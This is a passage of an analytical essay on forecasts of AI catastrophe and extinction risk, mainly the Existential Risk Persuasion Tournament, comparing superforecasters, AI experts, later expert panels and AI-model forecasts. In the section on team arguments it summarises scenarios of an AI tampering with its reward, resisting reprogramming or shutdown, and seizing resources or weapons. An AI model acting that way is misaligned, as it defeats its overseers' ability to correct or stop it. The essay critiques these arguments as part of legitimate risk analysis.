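The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates implies that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes.

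The ranking also changes with the forecast date. For 2030, the superforecasters ranked AI below asteroids and other natural causes as an extinction risk, but for 2050 they ranked it first. Hadshar describes AI extinction risk as roughly an order of magnitude above nuclear extinction risk for both 2050 and 2100. This overstates the difference, since the medians differ by factors of three and five.

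The same write-up says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural extinction risks, if not on their size. That isn't right for AI, since Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war. They also disagree about engineered pathogens, which Ord rated about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. Ord was estimating a broader outcome over a slightly longer period, but it is hard to see how that could reverse the order.

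FRI asked about total risk separately. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to only about 0.47%. The gap needn't be a mistake, because separate medians don't have to add up to the median total. If three people each give 3% to a different danger and zero to the others, the median for every danger is 0% and the median total is 3%. Some forecasters may also have had unlisted dangers in mind.

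The experts' forecasts for all causes combined were higher than those for AI alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert across all specialities gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. These totals are easy to confuse with the AI forecasts. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger correctly gave the two groups' estimates of AI extinction as 3% and 0.38%, but later gave them as 6% and 1%.

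Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares, at about 0.004%. This counts against the idea that experts overrate every danger. Karger called it one of his favourite findings because it meant that the experts were not uniformly more worried. He pointed out that the geological record gives forecasters a starting point for asteroids. The agreement is good evidence that the experts can handle small probabilities when they have data, but weaker evidence about who is right on AI, where there are no data.

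AI stands out as the main area of disagreement only when the gap is measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, the superforecasters disagreed about equally with the AI experts and the nuclear experts. The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction from AI is 7.9 times the superforecasters' estimate, and the nuclear experts' 0.55% estimate for nuclear extinction is 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate for that risk.

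Hadshar also lists forecasts from outside the tournament. The forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. Both are between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates. An earlier estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 was 0.0005%, hundreds of times lower than the superforecasters' figure. In FRI's separate survey of the public, which asked for answers in percentages, the median was 0.001% for 2030 and 1% for 2050, the latter close to the AI experts' 1.1%.

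### If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070

A superforecaster might give a low estimate for 2100 because they expect powerful AI to come late, or because they expect it to be fairly safe whenever it comes. The tournament's questions can't distinguish between these reasons. To try to separate them, the postmortem survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 or, in a second version, that transformative AI had. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts.

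| Question | Superforecasters (78 people) | AI experts (21 to 23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Assuming AGI by 2070 multiplies the superforecasters' estimate by more than four and the experts' by three. This narrows the gap between the groups just from a factor of nine to a factor of six, though it should have removed the gap if they disagreed only about timing. Extending the date to 2200 narrows the gap more, to a factor of about two.

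The superforecasters' answers are consistent with each other, as far as medians can show. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and put the risk by 2100 at 1% if that happened. Those scenarios therefore contribute 0.13 percentage points, more than half of their 0.225% total risk by 2100. The rest would come from scenarios in which AGI arrives after 2070 or a less capable system does the damage.

But the survey's question, unlike the tournament's question about AI, didn't name AI as the cause of extinction. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same as the survey answers given AGI. Taken literally, this means that the assumption of AGI didn't change either group's estimate.

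Participants probably didn't mean this. The question begins by assuming AGI, so they would likely have been thinking about AI when they answered, and most of them had just spent months forecasting extinction caused by AI. The expert totals also come from specialists in every field, so the match at 6% could be a coincidence. Still, the claim that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their estimates depends on how they read one short question.

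The experts' lower answers for transformative AI are also puzzling, since an economy growing by more than 15% a year sounds at least as dramatic as cheap AI workers. Perhaps they reasoned that people in such a world would already have lived through at least one year of very powerful AI and benefited from it. With about 23 experts, the difference between 6% and 3% could equally be noise.

### Where forecasters would put extra money

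Surveys before and after the tournament asked participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second.

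People who put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% still wanted the next dollar to go to AI risk. Hadshar attributes this to their belief that AI risk was underfunded at the time. The first two questions are about adding to existing efforts, so a risk that few people work on can come first even if it is not the largest. The $50 billion question leaves out existing efforts, and both groups gave AI a smaller share there than on the first two.

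Another, simpler explanation is that AI had the highest median extinction estimate of any single danger for 2100, even among superforecasters. Anyone who cared mainly about extinction would put AI first regardless of funding, while anyone who cared nearly as much about a billion deaths would lean towards nuclear weapons. The survey answers don't reveal which of these motives respondents had. They do show that people can think a risk is unlikely and still give it high priority, although the superforecasters' 0.38% is often quoted as a reason to ignore the subject. However, the money was hypothetical, and all the respondents had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk.

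### Later estimates from experts and AI models

Since the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has put a similar question to two other groups of forecasters. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI surveys repeatedly and last asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The other is a group of AI models, whose forecasts appear on the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) dashboard. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced the dashboard in September, gives both sets of figures.

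| Forecasters | When | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 9% |
| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 20% (all experts) |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

All of these set the threshold for catastrophe at the death of a tenth of humanity, but they treat causes differently. The XPT asked whether AI would "cause" the deaths, LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, and AIRO requires AI to be the proximate (immediate) cause. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus might therefore count only in the XPT. The published LEAP and AIRO figures also cover only catastrophe, so they can't be compared with the XPT's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

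The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 is less than half that of the XPT's AI experts, even though AI had advanced enormously in between. This doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP is a different panel from the XPT's volunteers, many of whom had links to effective altruism, and its narrower wording should lower its estimates somewhat. For 2030, the XPT experts' 0.35% covered a little over eight years from 2022, while the LEAP experts' 0.3% covered about four and a half years from mid-2026, so the LEAP estimate is about 50% higher per year. The LEAP experts' 0.3% is also 30 times the superforecasters' estimate, which covered nearly twice as much time.

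The estimates depend a lot on what people assume about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the LEAP experts to consider two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
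| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow-progress figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the XPT's superforecasters, and the rapid-progress figures are close to those of its AI experts. Since the superforecasters of 2022 did expect slower progress, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that expectations about progress caused the original gap. Different people answered in 2026, and most of the gap had remained when a postmortem question fixed the arrival of AGI. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists among the LEAP experts generally agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules.

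The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models instead of human forecasters. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which FRI chose by their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The dashboard's main figure is the median of the four forecasts. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%.

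FRI argues that these forecasts should be taken seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own forecasting test, in July 2026. That is a real achievement, but like the superforecasters' own record, it is based on short-term questions.

The models' medians are close to those of the XPT's AI experts, at 12.3% against 12% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% against 20% for any catastrophe. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because the tournament's results have been public since 2023 and a model that searches for estimates of AI risk could easily find them. The four models also come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and were probably trained on much of the same text.

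The Forecasting Research Institute also asked each model for its estimates if AI capabilities in March 2027 were at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The LEAP experts' estimates varied much more, by a factor of twelve between slow and rapid progress, but those two scenarios differ by far more than six months of slightly faster progress.

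The dashboard's figures can change within weeks. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) reported less than 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, down from 6% at launch. His figure for any catastrophe was 8.5%, the same as at launch. With four forecasts, the median is the midpoint between the middle two, so a change in one model's forecast can shift it.

Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Their forecast of the total could have been accurate without helping them. The XPT's medians have the same limitation, since a government can't tell from a 2% chance of catastrophe whether to guard against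 engineered viruses, automated weapons or something else.

Harford sees more promise in AIRO's questions about smaller harms, which start at losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe and count these events, unlike extinction, and he thinks they might reveal something about the larger risks.

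## What the teams argued and how little the two groups moved

Participants argued about AI for months before making their final forecasts. Each team summarised its members' arguments in a written rationale. Hadshar sorts the arguments about AI catastrophe and extinction under six questions and quotes nine teams. The rationales include arguments from both sides but don't show how many people held each view.

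### Whether advanced AI would arrive in time

Participants with low forecasts argued that researchers would need at least one more scientific breakthrough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). One team called existing research a "dead end for AGI", and some members of another thought researchers would first have to understand the human mind better. Teams also pointed to failed predictions, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A less familiar argument was that attacks would hold AI back, because states, criminals, protesters and cryptocurrency miners in need of computing power might have reasons to corrupt an AI's training data or sabotage the buildings that house it.

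Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to recent progress in AI. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. Newer systems could write code, solve mathematics problems and turn descriptions into pictures. One forecaster thought most researchers would have called this very unlikely ten years earlier. Others compared the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 with the previous 78. They argued that even a fraction of the earlier period's growth in computing would give AI developers far more processing power within a couple of decades.

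Both sides could cite bad predictions. Enthusiasts had often expected human-level AI too early, while forecasters had often underestimated progress on particular tasks. One team accepted that progress on particular tasks had been fast but said this was not the same as AGI. Since 2022, developers have made enormous progress while still using deep learning, the method behind GPT-3, which counts heavily against the "dead end" claim.

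### Means and motive

According to one team, perhaps the most common argument against human extinction from AI was that killing all but 5,000 people would be "incredibly difficult". Two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the rest of the world. Another team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt such people down than to exterminate the world's raccoons. The AI would also need time to take over mines, chip supplies and robots, during which the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries could attack it. AI might help the defenders too, for example by making treatments for engineered diseases easier to develop.

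On the other side, teams listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-copying nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet. One team imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to launch nuclear weapons and then launches them. Doubters replied that designing a deadly pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that an AI might not manage it without human help.

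The argument about remote peoples is good against an AI that has to kill people group by group, but much weaker against one that makes the whole planet uninhabitable. One team gave the example of a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals corroding. The argument also can't explain much of the gap between the two groups, because their medians for 2100 imply fairly similar chances that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction (18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts).

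Sceptics also asked why an AI would want to harm anyone. One team thought a far superior AI might take as little notice of people as people take of ants, or might find people useful and prefer to control them. The team also thought such an AI would find many more resources in space than on Earth.

The more worried participants answered that an AI could be dangerous without ill intent. One team's AI expert argued that a system built to maximise a reward would usually find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. The AI would foresee that people who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, and it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Others suggested that an AI might convert all available matter into computers, or that several AIs might fight over resources and kill humans in the process. One team, which mistakenly listed the argument as a reason for a lower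 forecast, suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

The sceptics' point about ill intent doesn't address the worry about side effects, since people clear forests for farmland without hating them. The AI expert's argument also has gaps. It relies on the assumptions that the system would care about the reward itself rather than the task, and that it could win a struggle with the people trying to switch it off. The rationale refers to "the team's AI expert" in the singular, so this team may have had only one specialist making the case.

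### Speed, alignment and control

Several teams discussed whether AI might improve very suddenly. An AI about as good as a human researcher could redesign itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. One guess was that this feedback loop would start after computing power had grown by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude, or after equally large gains from better algorithms. Hadshar lists no arguments against a sudden jump, but anyone who thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs already had a reason to expect slower progress.

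Teams also disagreed about whether advanced AI would be misaligned, meaning its goals would differ from the ones people intended. Optimists said that AI safety was a growing field, that AI systems could help with safety research, and that some systems could monitor others. One team warned that people tend to underestimate defences when they have no past cases to count.

Pessimists thought safety research was falling behind. One team cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, whose participants underestimated AI progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only test related to safety. The team conceded that this was an isolated result. Others worried that companies would put profit first, or that developers would get only a few chances to correct a system that was quickly becoming more powerful.

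Some disagreements about control were partly factual. One participant saw no reason to involve AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, arguing that nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make an AI's speed useless. Another team reported that armed forces were looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, which would give them a reason to use AI. The tournament's nuclear experts could have helped settle the question.

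Optimists expected governments to regulate AI and people to stay "in the loop", while pessimists expected people to hand over important systems because it was efficient and convenient. A superforecaster with a doctorate in machine learning later added that even a very capable AI would have to wait for people to delegate work to it. The productivity gains from personal computers, for example, took decades to appear in economic statistics. This argument for delay would be weaker if an AI could take control without permission.

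### Why winning one argument changes little

The groups could end up far apart without disagreeing much on any one question. Suppose AI can cause extinction only if the answer to all six questions is yes. Someone who gives each yes a 56% probability, assuming the earlier answers were yes, gets 0.56⁶, or about 3.1%, for all six. Someone who gives each yes 40% gets about 0.41%. These results are close to the medians of the AI experts and the superforecasters, respectively.

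Suppose the worried person wins the argument about timing, and the sceptic raises that answer from 40% to 56%. The sceptic's estimate of extinction then rises only from 0.41% to 0.57%. The worried person has to win all six arguments to close the gap. Real forecasts were less simple, because AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden jump in ability, and many participants didn't multiply steps.

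McCluskey found a superforecaster who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they then accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey counted this as his main success, but he suspected that the superforecaster had other doubts they never got around to describing.

### How far the medians moved

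Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%, according to Karger in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. The table compares these figures with the final ones.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End of tournament | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% | down 24% |
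| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% | down 50% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | down 52% |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 12 | 7.9 | down 34% |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.5 | 2.1 | down 18% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as big as one from 1% to 2%, so log-odds suit small probabilities better than percentage points do.

How much the two groups converged on AI extinction depends on the measure. Morris, who wrote about the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for future tournaments, says participants disagreed about it nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. That is a fair description in log-odds, but the gap in percentage points more than halved. Karger described the ratio between the groups' estimates as roughly tenfold both before and after, and said that someone who cares only about ratios would see little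 convergence.

The two groups moved closer only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, so if the experts had stayed at 6%, the ratio between the medians would have grown from 12 to about 16.

If the groups had met halfway in log-odds between the superforecasters' initial 0.5% and the experts' 6%, both would have ended at about 1.8%. The experts moved towards that figure but stopped at 3%, while the superforecasters, who would have had to more than triple their estimate, lowered it to 0.38%. The halfway point between these final medians is about 1.1%, nearly three times the superforecasters' figure and a little over a third of the experts'.

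Karger also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on the total risk of extinction. For AI extinction by 2100, a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a change this large would be unlikely by chance alone. But the test treats the forecasts as independent, and if a dozen teammates lower their estimates after reading the same comment, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. Karger therefore didn't want to put much weight on the result.

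He also couldn't tell whether the debate or the news had changed the experts' minds. People were paying more attention to AI safety at the time, which might have reassured the experts. To separate these causes, the organisers would have needed a similar group of experts who read the news but took no part in the debate. Still, if the dates of the revisions showed that most experts lowered their estimates soon after meeting the superforecasters, persuasion would be the more likely cause.

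### What medians and dropouts can hide

The change in a group's median doesn't show how many of its members changed their minds. Suppose five experts give estimates of 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%. If only the middle expert changes, from 6% to 3%, the median halves. If instead the two lowest raise their estimates to 5% and the two highest lower theirs to 7%, four experts have moved much closer to agreement, but the median is still 6%.

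The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament changed few minds "even among the most active participants", but its announcement doesn't give the percentage who changed their minds for either the whole group or the most active members. The finding makes it harder to blame the lack of convergence entirely on people who weren't trying. However, the most active participants may also have had the strongest opinions, which would have made them the hardest to persuade.

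Dropouts can distort all of these measures, and about half of the experts missed at least part of the tournament. Suppose ten experts start at 6% and five leave. The other five debate with superforecasters, whose median stays at 0.5%, and lower their estimates to 2%.

| Measure at the end | Keeping the dropouts' old forecasts | Leaving the dropouts out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 4% | 2% |
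| Share of experts who revised | 50% | 100% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 8 | 4 |

Keeping the old forecasts of people who dropped out makes the debate look less persuasive than it was for those who took part, but leaving them out can exaggerate its effect if the most worried experts leave. The best approach is to compare the first and last forecasts of each person who finished. The tournament's public data should make this possible, although people who finish a four-month tournament may differ from those who don't.

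### What ideal reasoners would have done

In the working paper, Karger describes "minimal convergence" and calls it the project's most puzzling scientific question. This is puzzling because in theory, people who reason perfectly and trust each other should end up agreeing.

The theory concerns Bayesian reasoners, who start with a probability, called a prior, and multiply its odds by a factor that depends on how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the claim. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both start at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The expert sees evidence that roughly triples the odds and ends at 3%. The superforecaster sees different evidence that multiplies the odds by 0.38 and ends at 0.38%.

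When they meet, the superforecaster, who knows that the expert started at 1%, can infer from the expert's estimate of 3% that the expert has seen worrying evidence, and how strong it is. The expert can likewise infer from the superforecaster's 0.38% that the superforecaster has seen reassuring evidence. If their evidence is independent, both should apply both factors, which multiply to about 1.16, and end up at about 1.2%. They can do this without explaining their reasons. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge.

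Meeting halfway is a useful yardstick but not a test of rationality, because perfect reasoners wouldn't necessarily do it. If two of them had started at 5%, and reassuring evidence had lowered one's estimate to 3% and the other's to 0.38%, combining that evidence would bring them both down to about 0.2%, which is lower than either estimate.

The XPT's participants didn't meet the theory's conditions, and they probably had very different priors. McCluskey reports that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this understandable, because someone who follows AI through headlines would have seen people exaggerate its progress for 75 years, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. He thought the industry had recently switched to understating its progress, but he couldn't get the superforecasters to look closely enough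 to see why he thought so. He guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

Participants also lacked trust in one another. Karger recalled exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Ord's estimate would be evidence to someone who trusted him, but the superforecaster had no particular reason to, and the expert apparently offered none. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't, and thought most changes of mind might be "the blind leading the blind". A participant on the sceptical side similarly complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

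One superforecaster recalled that nearly everyone was working from the same basic information. If so, participants had little new evidence to exchange and disagreed mostly because they interpreted the same information differently. A biology expert who failed to convince superforecasters about engineered diseases partly blamed the tournament's rules against spreading dangerous information, which kept some people from sharing evidence they had.

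The participants may have been rational to move so little, since someone with good reason to doubt another person's judgement should give that person's estimate little weight. But at least one group must have been wrong about AI or about how much weight the other group's judgement deserved, and the lack of convergence doesn't show which.

### The search for confirming evidence

In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for a long time. Part of their evidence is that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

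Both findings fit the explanation. People have much more reason to look for facts that might prove their forecast wrong if it comes due in 2024 than if it comes due in 2100. People who mostly read and remember those who agree with them also tend to overestimate how common their view is. The worried participants probably did not exaggerate on purpose when they predicted other people's forecasts, since the organisers paid for accurate predictions.

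Other explanations fit too. Karger told Rodriguez that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its beginning. A worried expert could therefore expect an ordinary 2024 and a disastrous 2100 without having avoided any evidence. Worried participants might also have overestimated others' forecasts because they expected their arguments to persuade more people than they did. If distant deadlines encourage people to look only for evidence that supports their views, this should affect sceptics as well, because nobody will prove them wrong before 2100 either.

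Researchers could test the explanation more directly by examining what the participants wrote. Morris says that FRI planned to search the tournament's five million words for kinds of argument associated with accurate forecasts. The same text could show whether people cited sources from both sides and answered the strongest objections, though it wouldn't show what they read but didn't mention.

The 38 resolved questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored are less useful for studying why debates fail. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed about many of the short-range questions from which the organisers had hoped to learn about long-range risk.

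### What the participants blamed

Participants were more likely to blame the way the tournament worked. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread people's attention too thinly, and would have preferred to concentrate on two questions, about when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Researchers could check whether the teams that wrote most about AI also converged most. But Hadshar quotes only nine teams, and a team might have written more only because its members disagreed more. One superforecaster remembered plenty of discussion about AI, but said it "just didn't change people's minds".

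Others blamed the slow comment threads. Post timestamps could show how long people waited for replies and whether quick exchanges led to more revisions. But the organisers didn't schedule video calls for any team, so the data can't show whether live conversation would have worked better.

One participant thought hard about the first round of forecasts but lost interest when nobody on the team, including them, started a discussion. They also tired of rewording the same general scepticism for each question, and eventually asked to withdraw. On AI, the biology expert "just went with what everyone else was predicting". If the expert changed a forecast to match the team's, a researcher would count this as convergence even though nobody had persuaded the expert. Researchers can identify people who did very little by counting comments and revisions, but they can't detect this kind of copying that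 way.

Team loyalty is another possible cause, since participants spent weeks with their own group before the organisers merged the teams. The prizes may have added to it. Karger recalled that teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and people may prefer comments that support their own view. The forecasts from the second stage could show whether members moved towards their own team's median before they met the other group. But no teams were mixed from the start, so researchers can't measure how much the early separation mattered.

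Morris says that FRI had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together, and wanted to find out whether a quirk of the method had prevented this. FRI's remedy was a more structured debate, in which each side must show that it understands an argument before rebutting it, and both sides agree in advance which near-term events would change their minds.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a more focused debate between 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters. They worked only on AI for eight weeks, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 still rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release as one reason. FRI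 had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, but the result suggests that scattered attention and slow comment threads were probably not the main obstacles to agreement in 2022.

Karger wondered whether the organisers had asked people to agree on the wrong thing. For example, two people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten might both support making AI companies legally liable for harm. Participants in the XPT forecast events rather than choosing between policies, so the tournament can't show how often this would happen. But superforecasters and experts both wanted AI to get the largest share of any extra money for reducing existential risk, even though neither group had persuaded the other about the size of the risk.

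## Testing whose long-run estimates deserve more weight

After four months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about AI, and nobody can check their forecasts for 2100. To decide whom to trust, a reader can look at the AI estimates of participants who have shown a related skill. The organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did best gave unusually low estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since scored participants on their forecasts of events that have happened, and the most accurate gave about the same estimates of AI risk as everyone else.

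### The forecasts of the top reciprocal scorers

Reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for predicting the median forecasts of the superforecasters and experts. Hadshar lists the median AI forecasts of the top fifth of scorers in each group.

| Outcome | Top fifth of scorers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 16 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | 5 AI experts | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
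| AI extinction | 16 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction | 5 AI experts | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The top superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is less than a quarter of the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. The top experts' median is about a twelfth of the 3% median for all experts, which is below the median for all superforecasters.

The top scorers in the two groups also agreed with each other more than the full groups did, though not on every question. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2050 are almost the same, while the full groups' estimates differ by a factor of seven. But the top scorers' estimates of extinction by 2050 differ by a factor of 40, slightly more than the full groups' do.

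The top-scoring superforecasters differed from the rest mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was only slightly below the 2.13% for all superforecasters. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough figure for the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is about 5% for the top scorers and 18% for all superforecasters.

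The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk from every source, not just AI. Hadshar adds that this held among superforecasters and experts separately.

### Whether these people deserve more weight

People who predict their peers' forecasts well also tend to forecast short-range events well, and good short-range forecasters may also be better at forecasting distant events. If both are true, the top scorers deserve more trust, and the best estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 should move towards 0.1% or 0.2%.

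There is some evidence that people who predict their peers well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody has tested whether short-range accuracy carries over to forecasts 80 years out. Even if both links hold, predicting peers could be only weakly related to long-run accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.6 for the first link and 0.2 for the second. If there is no other connection, predicting peers has a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy over 80 years and accounts for about 1.4% of the variance in long-run accuracy. A reader who gives the top scorers much more weight is assuming considerably higher correlations than these.

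Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so another possible explanation for their advantage is that they knew how other superforecasters tend to forecast.

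Familiarity is a weaker explanation for why higher scorers within each group also gave lower estimates, but it could still explain part of this pattern. An expert who knew several superforecasters would have found them easier to predict and might also have picked up some of their scepticism.

The pattern inside the groups has another explanation. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That alone would lower their reciprocal scores, even if their own estimates were right. For example, someone who correctly believed that the risk was 30%, but wrongly assumed that most participants agreed, would score badly.

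To their credit, the top scorers don't seem to have simply assumed that everyone agreed with them. The 16 superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.088%, well below both of the medians they had to predict, so some of them must have understood that others were more worried. That is a useful skill in a debate.

The five experts are too few to tell us much, since their median is just the third-highest forecast. According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less. The median of five AI experts picked at random would therefore be that low a little more than one time in ten. The result is suggestive, especially since the superforecasters show the same pattern, but luck could have produced the expert figure.

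The essay also objects to using reciprocal scoring for AI risk at all. Defenders of the method assume that people who work harder get closer to the truth. But if hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind about AI extinction, extra work may only make them better at guessing what others will say. This objection seems too strong, because participants did have relevant evidence about how fast AI was improving. It is fair when applied to what would happen after people built very powerful AI, the part of the question for which participants had the least evidence.

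The method may also work less well in a second tournament, because participants could score well by looking up the XPT's published medians of 0.38% and 3% and entering something close to them. The essay calls such published figures a "focal point", a term from game theory for an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

Real outcomes are a better test than other people's opinions, provided the questions are relevant. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

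Participants had forecast prices, quantities, test scores and yes-or-no events, so the researchers needed a common scale for accuracy. They reported differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely accuracy scores are spread. If those scores follow a bell curve, a person one standard deviation above the median is more accurate than about 84% of participants.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than the educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about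 the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The two groups tied overall but differed more on some subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

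On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Which group comes out ahead therefore depends partly on how many questions cover each subject.

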